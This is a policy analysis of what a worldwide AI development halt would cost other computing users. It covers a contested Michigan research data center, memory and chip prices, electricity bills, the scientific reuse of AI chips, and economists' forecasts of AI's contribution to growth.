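The university had sent the water utility a legal threat the day before the utility's vote. The university argued that a pause must be based on a real shortage of capacity, and called this pause "unlawfully discriminatory" because it singled out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact". The utility's director replied that he believed the utility had acted lawfully, according to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*.

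The utility's sewage works has an estimated 4 to 5 million gallons a day of spare capacity. The finished center might use up to 650,000 gallons a day, at most a sixth of that. This estimate, from the university, is more than triple the 200,000 gallons a day that the utility assessed in 2025. A commercial data center proposed nearby could need a further million. Together the two would take up about a third or more of the spare capacity, which Stumbo wants to keep for new homes and businesses. The university is considering cooling with reclaimed wastewater, which would greatly reduce its demand for drinking water.

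On November 19 the Regents voted 7 to 1 to spend up to $785 million on construction, and promised the surrounding area $5 million over five years (Giella 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). Regent Paul Brown, who cast the only vote against, told WEMU that the university could find a better location in a community that would consent (*U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township*, 2026). Township officials promised to use every legal means to stop the project (Allnutt 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*). State legislators have introduced a bill to end the university's zoning exemption.

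The pauses haven't yet delayed any research. Construction isn't due to start until late 2027, and both pauses will expire before then unless the township and the utility renew them. The planned opening has slipped from 2030 to 2031, but neither side has blamed the pauses for this. Funding may be a greater obstacle. The university is counting on $300 million from Los Alamos, but the laboratory told Giella that it has no binding obligation and that the classified center isn't in its parent agency's planned budget.

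Opponents are targeting the research center deliberately, whereas the MIRI draft might cover a gaming café by accident. Many object specifically to nuclear weapons research near their homes, and the United Tribes of Michigan fears damage to burial sites. The unintended loss would fall on the medical and climate researchers who share the project. According to a critic interviewed in WEMU's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center* (2026), they would get 10 megawatts and Los Alamos 100. If that is right, the academic part alone would fall below even New York's 20-megawatt threshold. The university could protect those researchers by building their part separately, though they would lose whatever they gain from sharing power lines, staff and expertise with the laboratory.

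Residents and the university also disagree about what to call the building. The university says it is "not a commercial data center" because it won't run streaming, shopping or cloud services. A resident who works in the industry told Planet Detroit that a 100-megawatt site counts as a large data center regardless of its use. Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about the building's use and the other is about its size. New York's order would exempt the center because of the work it does, while Ypsilanti's pauses name it because of the equipment inside. Oracle and OpenAI are building a data center fourteen times as powerful a short drive away in Saline Township.

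### Would builders simply move elsewhere?

Defenders of local limits usually argue that they do little harm because companies build somewhere else. What happened in Johor supports this. For most online services the distance hardly matters, because a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. Moving a server from Dublin to Stockholm adds about 16 thousandths of a second to each round trip, which nobody watching a film would notice.

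Some services are harder to move. Banks often keep two live copies of their records in different buildings and don't confirm a payment until both have saved it. If each payment required ten round trips between buildings 1,600 kilometers apart, the distance would add 0.16 seconds, and other payments that needed the same record would have to wait. Cloud companies therefore place these buildings within about 100 kilometers of each other. Laws on where firms may keep personal data also limit the choice of country. Data centers for research are even harder to place, because scientists want them near their university and few places have enough spare power. The University of Michigan ruled out its own campus for one because the campus lacked the electrical infrastructure.

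Relocation also prevents a local limit from enforcing an AI halt. A developer refused permission in New York can train the same model in Texas or Johor. A halt therefore has to be worldwide, and a worldwide limit on data centers would remove the option of building elsewhere, which kept the cost low in Singapore. Every service that wanted more computing would have to get it from existing capacity.

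If governments froze the total electricity use of the world's data centers and switched off every AI server, other uses could grow into the freed power, which would be about 20% of the total. If those uses grew by 9% a year, the rate the International Energy Agency expected for ordinary servers, they would use up the freed power in under three years. In a real halt it would probably run out sooner, because existing AI systems would keep running. If the 9% growth somehow lasted thirty years, demand from non-AI uses would be thirteen times today's.

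Efficiency gains could make up some of the shortfall. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that computing work in data centers grew about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only about 6%. Companies achieved this partly by moving work from small, half-idle server rooms into large, well-run sites. They can make that move only once, and later gains depend more on better chips, which the MIRI draft's research limits might slow. Even so, a freeze lasting a year or two would probably cause little more than higher prices and postponed projects. A freeze lasting decades would force services to compete for a fixed supply of electricity, and universities and public library archives would struggle to outbid banks.

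A worldwide halt doesn't require such a freeze. Under chip rules like the MIRI draft's, other data centers could expand wherever the local grid allowed. Inspectors would still have to check that new buildings contained what their owners declared. This is easier for halls of ordinary servers than for supercomputers, because owners could hide few AI chips in a rack that draws only 8 kilowatts.

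## Would ordinary computing become cheaper or dearer?

An AI halt would probably make data center machines cheaper at first for banks, universities and others still allowed to build data centers, because AI companies would stop outbidding them for memory, chips and electricity. Later, the machines could become more expensive than they would have been without the halt, because AI companies also fund much of the research and many of the factories that improve chips. Prices could stay lower for a year or two or for several decades, depending mostly on how much of that progress other customers would pay for.

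### What AI demand has done to prices

Memory prices have risen most. DRAM is the working memory in every phone, laptop and server. World sales of it reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Manufacturers shipped only about 4% more memory, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold, to $1.90 per gigabit. Before the boom it was 20 to 30 cents. The 128 gigabits in a 16-gigabyte laptop would cost $32 at 25 cents per gigabit and $243 at the new price. The average includes the expensive memory in AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to what laptop makers pay.

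People who never use AI pay more for memory because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply and can choose what to produce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several layers of DRAM. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM takes up about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers were also moving their best production lines to server memory. Prices therefore rose even where demand was weak. The research firm TrendForce expected notebook makers to buy fewer solid-state drives in the first quarter of 2026 and to pay over 40% more for them. *Samsung and SK Hynix are jacking up DRAM prices* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to concentrate on business customers.

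Shoppers have seen smaller increases than manufacturers, partly because memory is only one component of a device. The German statistics office publishes some of the clearest figures, in Destatis' *Computer und Spielekonsolen im Oktober 2026 deutlich teurer als ein Jahr zuvor* (2026):

| Product in Germany | Price change, 2020 to 2025 | Price change, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | −9.3% | +14.9% |
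| Desktop PCs | −16.3% | +13.1% |
| Games consoles | −4.2% | +13.0% |
| Phones without a contract | −11.7% | +12.2% |
| Televisions | −22.4% | −9.2% |
| All consumer prices | +21.9% | +2.8% |

One year of increases more than canceled five years of decline in laptop prices. Hard drive prices rose 40.8% in the same year. Destatis attributes the increases partly to demand for storage in AI data centers. Televisions, which need little memory, kept getting cheaper, so a general rise in the cost of electronics is an unlikely explanation.

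American figures are harder to interpret. Richter (2026) calculated in *Second Wave of Inflation* that import prices for computers, accessories and chips rose 26.9% in the year to October 2026, before tariffs. That category includes AI chips, so the figure exaggerates the effect on households. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) blamed rising prices on both data center construction and a war that had disrupted oil supplies. One of them, from an association of building contractors, said that data center developers accept higher prices to stay on schedule, while more expensive materials are slowing the construction of homes and of factories unrelated to AI.

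Graphics cards need a lot of memory too. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 256 gigabits, so at the average prices above, the cost of its memory would have risen from $64 to $486. The increase is about a fifth of the card's $2,000 launch price. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that demand for graphics memory had weakened, partly because NVIDIA had lowered its sales targets for the next series of cards, but that graphics memory prices were still rising.

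Forecasters badly underestimated the drop in shipments. In January, Counterpoint expected phone shipments to fall 2.1% in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive*. By the third quarter, shipments of phones and PCs were down about 20%. Observers now expect memory prices to keep climbing through 2027, according to Wang's (2026) *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. The chairman of Transcend, which sells memory products, thinks prices are close to leveling off but sees little chance of a fall.

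### Electricity bills

Researchers disagree about whether data centers raise household electricity bills, because two effects work against each other. A new data center can force a region to build power plants and lines, which everyone helps to pay for, but it also spreads the cost of the existing grid over more electricity sales.

Evidence that data centers raise electricity bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor recalculated the auction for the year beginning June 2025 without data centers, and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost to them. That is about $140 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities projected in 2025 that data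 centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8% across the United States by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

Wiser and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found the opposite pattern in past data. Between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to fall, after inflation, in the American states where demand grew fastest. Both results could be right, because growth in demand costs more to serve once a grid runs short of capacity, and most of this period came before the current surge, when many regions still had spare power plants.

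### What would fall if AI companies stopped buying

A halt on developing new AI wouldn't necessarily stop AI companies from buying hardware, because they could keep running existing systems. The latest jump in memory prices has come largely from running AI. Counterpoint's analysts found that HBM's share of DRAM sales fell in the third quarter of 2026 because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster. They attribute that growth to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and need many ordinary servers as well as AI chips. If a halt ended training but use of agents kept growing, memory could stay expensive.

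Prices would fall much more reliably if the halt also capped the production of AI chips, as the MIRI draft would allow. Each new AI chip needs its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so making fewer would free production lines for phone and laptop memory. Memory prices can fall quickly. When pandemic demand faded, Micron's revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion the next, mostly because of lower prices. Shoppers would probably wait several months longer for cheaper devices, until manufacturers had used up the memory they had bought at high prices. Lenovo, for example, had been stockpiling.

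Electricity prices would respond slowly, and some bills could rise. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year for its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a fifth of them to data centers. Customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward the grid. If the data centers close, the same $1 billion is spread over 8 billion kilowatt-hours, and the charge rises to 12.5 cents. Prices would fall at the next auctions in regions short of power plants, such as PJM's, but customers in regions that had just finished building for data centers would still have to pay for what was built.

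### Could scientists use the idle AI chips?

If AI companies had chips to spare, scientists could use some of them immediately. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025), by researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains that a scientist may need a large cluster only a few times a month, but cloud companies often can't supply enough GPUs at once. In one performance study, the cloud company charged $4,000 for machines that sat waiting for others that never became available. Research groups with one-off grants can't easily sign the long contracts that secure a supply.

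Spare chips could also be very cheap to rent. Sochat and Milroy give Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s as $55 to $92 an hour on demand, or about $31 if reserved in advance, which is about $4 per chip. Each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, which cost 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with idle chips would also have to pay staff and maintain the building, but would gain from any price above these running costs.

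AI chips' weak FP64 speed, on which many simulations rely, reduces their value to science. Dongarra and colleagues list how NVIDIA's designs have changed over three generations:

| Chip | FP64 speed, trillion operations per second | FP16 speed, trillion operations per second | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 on its matrix units | 989 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 8 |
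| Vera Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 22 |

How much science the idle chips could do depends on their generation. Epoch AI counted 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest AI data centers. If owners released 1% of that capacity, about 158,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips were all H100s, scientists would get up to 10.6 exaflops of FP64 arithmetic, nearly six times El Capitan's measured speed. If the chips were all Vera Rubins, scientists would get only about 39,000 of them and 1.3 exaflops, which is less than El Capitan's speed.

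These FP64 figures understate how well newer chips would run simulations limited by memory speed, such as climate models. Vera Rubin's memory is 4.6 times as fast as the H200's, so these simulations could run several times faster on it despite its lower FP64 speed. Programs that solve large, dense sets of equations in FP64 could take twice as long as on the H200. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would be harder to reuse, since scientists have written few programs for them.

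Power would limit how long a laboratory could run the donated chips. Running 158,000 H100s takes about 240 megawatts, eight times what El Capitan draws, and the electricity costs about $166 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A funding agency might reasonably choose to run a tenth of them.

The chips would also wear out. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts their useful life at one to three years, compared with the five or six that companies assume in their accounts. He contrasts them with optical fiber left over from the 2001 telecom crash, which buyers got cheaply and used for decades. But his estimate relies partly on the opinion of one unnamed Google engineer, and scientific machines have lasted longer. Oak Ridge ran its Summit supercomputer, with more than 27,000 NVIDIA GPUs, from 2018 to 2024. Kshirsagar also argues that new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive,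 but a halt that froze chip designs would largely remove that problem.

Even long-lived chips wouldn't last through a thirty-year halt. If one in ten of the surviving chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years and an eighth after twenty. Scientists would then have to get replacements from an industry that had lost its biggest customers.

### Who pays for better chips?

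TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so its accounts give the best view of AI's share of revenue from them. In January 2026 the company told investors that AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion. Advanced processes, meaning 7 nanometers or finer, brought in 74% of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints chips. If accelerators made up 18% of total revenue and all used advanced processes, AI provided roughly a quarter of TSMC's advanced-chip revenue. The current share is probably higher, because the accelerator figure leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centers, and AI purchases kept growing in 2026.

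Losing a quarter of sales would matter because much of the cost of a chip is fixed. A chip maker spends billions of dollars developing a new process, and Sochat and Milroy put the price of one factory at $5 billion to more than $20 billion. Suppose fixed costs make up half the price of a wafer, and AI companies buy a quarter of all wafers. Without them, the fixed cost per wafer would rise by a third, and the price by about 17%. If AI companies bought half of all wafers, the price would rise by 50%. A manufacturer that couldn't raise its price that much would wait longer before building for the next generation.

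In a shortage, demand from AI companies makes it harder for other buyers to get chips. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026) points out that AI chips and other chips often share production lines, and that manufacturers give priority to the more profitable AI chips. A phone maker therefore loses out to AI companies this year but benefits in later years from the factories they fund.

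The opposing view is that phone sales paid for earlier generations of chipmaking technology and could do so again. In 2020 smartphones brought in 48% of TSMC's revenue, and high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, brought in 33%. Apple introduced iPhones with chips made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2018, its 5-nanometer process in 2020 and its 3-nanometer process in 2023. NVIDIA launched the H100 on a version of the 5-nanometer process in 2022, about two years after phone buyers had started paying for it, so on this view AI companies benefited from progress they hadn't funded.

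The revenue figures support this view fairly well. Without any AI accelerators, TSMC's 2025 revenue would still have been about $100 billion, more than twice its total revenue in 2020, when it was developing the 3-nanometer process. Phone sales might also recover if memory became cheaper. But the view has two weaknesses. Each generation of factories costs more than the last, so revenue that was enough in 2020 may not be enough by 2035. Phones also don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in AI chips. HBM was first made for graphics cards, but AI companies now buy most of it, and no phone maker would pay for faster versions. A halt could therefore leave the transistors in phones improving at nearly their old pace while the fast memory that simulations need hardly improved.

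Scientific machines are the most exposed, because laboratories no longer have much influence over chip design. They used to be the first and largest buyers of new technology. Dongarra and colleagues write that scientific computing is now a niche that depends on hardware built for much larger markets, and that vendors are reluctant to optimize for it while AI and cloud customers provide most of their revenue. One result is the fall in FP64 speed over three generations. Scientists have accepted it because the same chips gave them faster memory and low-precision arithmetic that no laboratory could have afforded to develop.

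It's unclear whether laboratories would get better chips if the AI market disappeared. Some designers might return to FP64, but they would have few customers. If designing a suitable chip cost $500 million, spreading that over the roughly 44,000 chips in a machine like El Capitan would add about $11,000 per chip, a large increase but one a national laboratory could afford. A university that wanted 100 chips would depend on many other buyers choosing the same design. China's LineShine shows that a determined government can pay for its own processor, so the flagship machines would probably survive, but smaller centers would have less choice and pay more.

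### What export controls did to chip makers

American export controls cut some chip makers off from customers, so they are a partial test of how lost sales affect the industry. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under controls with similar companies whose customers didn't. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected around the announcement, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profitability, bank borrowing and employment fell afterward. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they turned to suppliers or buyers at home or in friendly countries instead.

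The effect on research spending is less certain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes many such controls, estimated in 2025 that a complete loss of the Chinese market, which hasn't happened, would cut American chip companies' sales by about $77 billion in the first year and their research spending by about a quarter. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion when the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025. But its research spending had already risen from $7.3 billion in the financial year when the main controls began to $12.9 billion two years later, because AI companies elsewhere bought far more than China had.

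An AI halt would remove that cushion, since it would restrict AI companies everywhere at once. Micron's slump after the pandemic may be a better guide to the effects of a general loss of sales. When its revenue halved, Micron kept research spending at about $3.1 billion but cut spending on factories and equipment from about $12 billion to less than $8 billion. This suggests that a halt would reduce factory construction first, and research later if sales never recovered, though one bad year doesn't show what a company would do in a permanently smaller market.

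Crosignani and colleagues' result also covers only companies that lost customers. Some of NVIDIA's Chinese competitors gained from the controls, but a worldwide halt would leave no rival industry to replace the lost research.

A legal freeze on better AI chips would do more harm than the loss of AI companies' orders alone. If AI companies stopped buying, phone makers, governments or car makers could pay more to keep progress going. A freeze could ban the research no matter who paid for it, if officials read the MIRI draft's ban on better AI-relevant chips to include the transistors and memory that all chips share. Computing would still improve somewhat, because older factories charge less once they have recovered their building costs and programmers can make better use of existing chips. But those gains are limited, and experienced engineers would retire during the freeze without training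 successors.

### How much has faster computing contributed?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much several fields owe to faster computers. For each field they collected a record of results and of the computing power behind them. They then fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, so that each step along the line means ten times as much computing. The share of variation is how much of the difference between results the line accounts for:

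| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about one-third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |
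| Computer chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Computer Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |

Weather has the best evidence of the three practical fields. The error in American forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, while the weather agency's computing power grew by about half each year. Satellites and science also improved over those decades, and two things that improve steadily will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but answer that forecasters test the effect directly, by letting a model run for longer than a real forecast would allow and checking whether it does better. They add that owners wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that made no difference. Both arguments show that computing helps, but neither shows that it accounts for exactly 73%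 or 94% of the progress.

The protein and oil results are much weaker. The protein result rests on only five systems, because the roughly 200 papers reviewed had usable computing figures for no others. One of the five was AlphaFold2, which also had a new design, so the result attributes some of the design's gains to computing. The oil result uses data from BP alone, because the data for the three other companies in the original plan were too thin or looked unreliable. It also required removing a trend, since the success rate with the same computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Taken literally, this means a company that succeeded 70% of the time and froze its computers would find nothing after five years, which is hard to believe.

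Each equal improvement takes ten times as much computing as the last, so slower growth in computing would slow progress roughly in proportion. Computing power increases tenfold in about 13 years at 20% annual growth and in about 24 years at 10%. Over a thirty-year halt, the weather line implies that three-day forecasts would improve by about 0.8 degrees Fahrenheit at 20% growth and 0.4 degrees at 10%. The 0.4-degree difference is about an eighth of the 2017 error.

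That may overstate the loss, because the line describes how forecasters worked before 2018. If AI weather models keep improving under the draft's research exemption, forecasters will depend less on raw speed. The line could also understate the loss in fields where a simulation is useful only above a certain size.

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) makes similar estimates for the whole American economy. It attributes to information technology about 1.5 of the 3.1 percentage points of yearly growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2004, and about 0.6 of 1.6 points between 2004 and 2012. Thompson and colleagues summarize that research as showing that information technology produced more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974.

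If a halt cut the more recent contribution in half, growth would fall by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and after thirty years output per hour would be about 9% lower than without the halt. If the halt cut the contribution by a quarter, output per hour would be about 5% lower.

Those figures are a rough guide to scale and may be too high. Information technology in these studies includes software and communications equipment as well as faster chips. Much of the past gain came from businesses adopting computers for the first time, which they can't do again. Businesses can also keep finding uses for existing machines after chips stop improving. In the fields Thompson and colleagues studied, doubling computing power raised performance by only about 1 to 8%. Some of the future contribution would also come from AI, which the halt would give up by design. But Byrne and colleagues argued that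 official statistics had understated how fast chip prices were falling, which would make computing's past contribution larger.

### When the gain would turn into a loss

Suppose a halt immediately lets a buyer get more computing for the same money, but the amount of computing a dollar buys then grows more slowly than the 20% a year it would have otherwise. The table shows how long the slower growth would take to cancel the initial gain for three buyers. For a laptop buyer, the halt reverses the 15% price rise of 2026. A scientist who rents GPUs is assumed to pay half as much. For a company that buys memory, the price returns to its level of a year earlier, about 4.5 times lower.

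| Yearly improvement during the halt | Laptop buyer | Scientist renting GPUs | Memory buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (phones pay for most progress) | 8 years | 41 years | 89 years |
| 15% | 3 years | 16 years | 35 years |
| 10% (earlier illustration) | 1.6 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0% (complete freeze) | 9 months | 4 years | 8 years |

The calculation favors the halt because it assumes that today's high prices would otherwise last indefinitely. Memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, but their record profits give them reason to build factories. If new factories would have ended the shortage by 2030 anyway, a halt that began in 2027 would give laptop and memory buyers about three years of cheaper memory. After that, the halt would no longer lower the prices they pay, but it would still leave them with slower chips. Scientists who rent GPUs might gain for longer,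 since without a halt AI companies could keep bidding up the price of the best chips for as long as AI stayed profitable.

If a halt stopped AI companies from buying hardware, ordinary users would probably pay less for computing in its first few years than they would have without it. By its second decade they would probably pay more, if chip progress slowed by even a quarter. Under a broad research freeze, the extra cost would arrive sooner. A halt that ended large training runs but left chip research alone could keep the extra cost small for decades, provided that phone makers and other customers kept paying for new factories.

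## How do these costs compare with the cost of halting AI itself?

If a halt stopped large training runs but left chip research alone, the world would probably lose much more from giving up better AI than from damage to other computing. If the halt also froze chip research, the damage to other computing could be about as large as the loss of better AI, at least on cautious forecasts of what AI will add to economic growth. If it dismantled the chip industry, the damage to other computing would probably exceed the loss of AI, unless the high forecasts for AI are right.

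### An account with five entries

Any comparison has to keep five entries apart, because they fall at different times and on different people:

| Entry | Examples | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefits of more capable AI (direct) | New cures, cheaper services, faster research | Grows every year |
| Written-off AI investment (direct) | Training centers with no further use, lower share prices | Mostly in the first year or two |
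| Spillover costs | Clusters that have to move, slower simulations, slower chip improvement | Partly once, partly compounding |
| Monitoring | Inspectors, devices attached to chips, paperwork | Every year |
| Gains to other users | Cheaper memory, more available builders and electricity | Mostly early |

AI for science is the easiest item to count twice. The MIRI draft would ban a larger successor to the DNA model Evo 2 unless officials exempted it. A halt doesn't aim to stop DNA models, so any drugs lost that way are a spillover. But forecasts of AI's effect on growth usually include its help to science. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists who explained their growth forecasts agreed that AI was most likely to raise output by helping with research. Using such a forecast as the direct cost and then adding the lost drugs as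 a spillover counts the drugs twice. The simplest fix is to count every loss of AI as a direct cost and only losses of other computing as spillover, though this somewhat understates the spillover.

Share prices cause a similar problem. An AI company's share price reflects the profits investors expect from future AI, so a crash in the shares and the loss of future AI are largely the same loss.

The benefit of cheaper memory is partly a transfer. If a laptop maker pays $100 less for memory, Samsung or another supplier receives $100 less. The world gains overall only when someone buys memory they would otherwise have gone without, or when factories and engineers are used for more useful work.

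### What AI spending adds now

Estimates of how much US economic growth comes from AI investment range from almost none to nearly all. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" in 2025.

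Most of the gap comes from imports. GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $40,000 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $40,000 to investment and subtract $40,000 for the import, so the purchase adds nothing to US output. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, tried to allow for this. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their result for the first quarter of 2026, when AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1%, after a subtraction of 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, left imports in and got a higher share for the second quarter. An analyst at Pantheon, whom Fortune (2026) quotes, counted only AI-related sectors and got a much lower one for 2025:

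| Estimate | Period | AI's share of US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% |
| Pantheon | First three quarters of 2025 | 12% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | Third quarter of 2025 | 39% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% |

Some reports go further and claim that AI is holding growth back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* gives an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. But that isn't the net effect, because the same equipment also counts as investment, which adds to GDP.

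None of these shares measures the cost of a halt. Investment is what people pay to get AI, and a halt would free the builders, electricians and chip factories to do other work. The lasting loss is whatever the investment would have produced. Apollo Global Management, also quoted by Fortune, expected the largest cloud companies to invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and the companies have since raised their plans. If a halt made a year of that spending worthless, the United States would lose 2% of one year's output, which is less than 0.1% a year when spread over a thirty-year halt.

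The shock in the first year could still be severe. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) is a private investor's model of a two-year global pause starting in 2028. It assumes that spending on AI training falls by 90%:

| Group of companies | Fall in value at once | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| Largest cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
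| Companies outside AI | 12% | 0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | 28% | 18% |

The investor admits that some of the assumptions are fairly arbitrary. One extreme assumption is that, without a pause, markets would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. One line of the output implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in a stock market worth $72 trillion, which is impossible. The comparisons between cases are more useful than the totals. A one-year pause lowers share prices by 28% and a four-year pause by 30%, so this cost depends little on the length of a halt. If most of AI's value comes from models that already exist, the fall is 22%.

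A stock market crash would also affect people who own no AI shares. Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in consumer spending to stock gains. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a common rule of thumb, the model's loss of $12.7 trillion after a year would reduce spending by about $380 billion, a little over 1% of US output. That would be a painful recession, but economies usually recover within a few years.

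Baker also thinks the rest of the economy would gain, because AI is taking real resources from it. He notes that companies in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Many economists also blame AI borrowing for most of a one-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government debt, though Baker isn't sure they are right. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at a 37.4% annual rate while housing investment, hurt by high mortgage rates, fell by 3.3%. Home buyers might therefore gain from a halt, unless they lost their jobs in the crash.

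### What more capable AI might be worth

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimates that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in benefits in 2024, about 0.3% of US output. The estimate is based on a survey that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. GDP misses almost all of this benefit, because many people use AI for free. Under the main proposals, users would keep the benefit, because existing systems would go on running.

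Effects on the whole economy are harder to find. Soto and colleagues note that experiments consistently show workers doing particular tasks faster with AI, but productivity growth hasn't clearly sped up in the industries most exposed to it. They suggest that companies use AI only lightly so far, and that speeding up one task does little when other tasks cause the delay.

Forecasts therefore have to do most of the work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, collected published estimates. Several concern total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. The last row adds a model from Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by the RAND Corporation:

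| Forecast | Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Less than 0.04 in the long run |
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| OECD, over ten years, in the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Economists' forecast for very rapid AI progress, compared with their ordinary forecast | 1.0 |
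| Sytsma, autonomous AI compared with AI tools, to 2045 | 2.6 (median), 3.8 (mean) |

Some theorists go higher still, with models in which AI automates research itself and growth accelerates without any clear limit.

Sytsma's comparison comes closest to the choice that a halt presents. It compares a future in which AI remains a set of specialized tools that help people work with one in which AI agents do any task at least as well as people and can copy themselves. By 2045 the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as large as the one with tools. A few extreme simulations raise that average. The median gap in annual growth, 2.6 percentage points, would make the economy with agents only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. Sytsma also assumes that researchers have worked out how to make such agents safe, which the MIRI agreement's drafters doubt.

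Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists for forecasts. The median forecast was US growth of about 2.5% a year, or 3.5% by 2050 if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the faster rate would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. The economists gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance, and their typical range for growth under it was 1% to 7%. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect models released later that year.

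*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread in forecasts mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, while most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed less about how quickly AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their evidence is more direct, since they asked the same people both questions. Even if forecasters agreed on how capable AI will become, they could therefore still disagree about the direct cost of a halt.

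### What a halt would leave in place

The low and middle forecasts are mostly about existing systems, so a halt that keeps those systems running would forgo much less growth than a shutdown. Aghion and Bunel, for example, started from the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with the help of other software. A halt would let companies go on adopting AI of that ability for decades. On these forecasts, a shutdown could reduce growth by up to 1.3 percentage points a year, and a halt by only a small part of that. The high forecasts are about systems that nobody has built yet, so a halt would give up nearly all of those gains.

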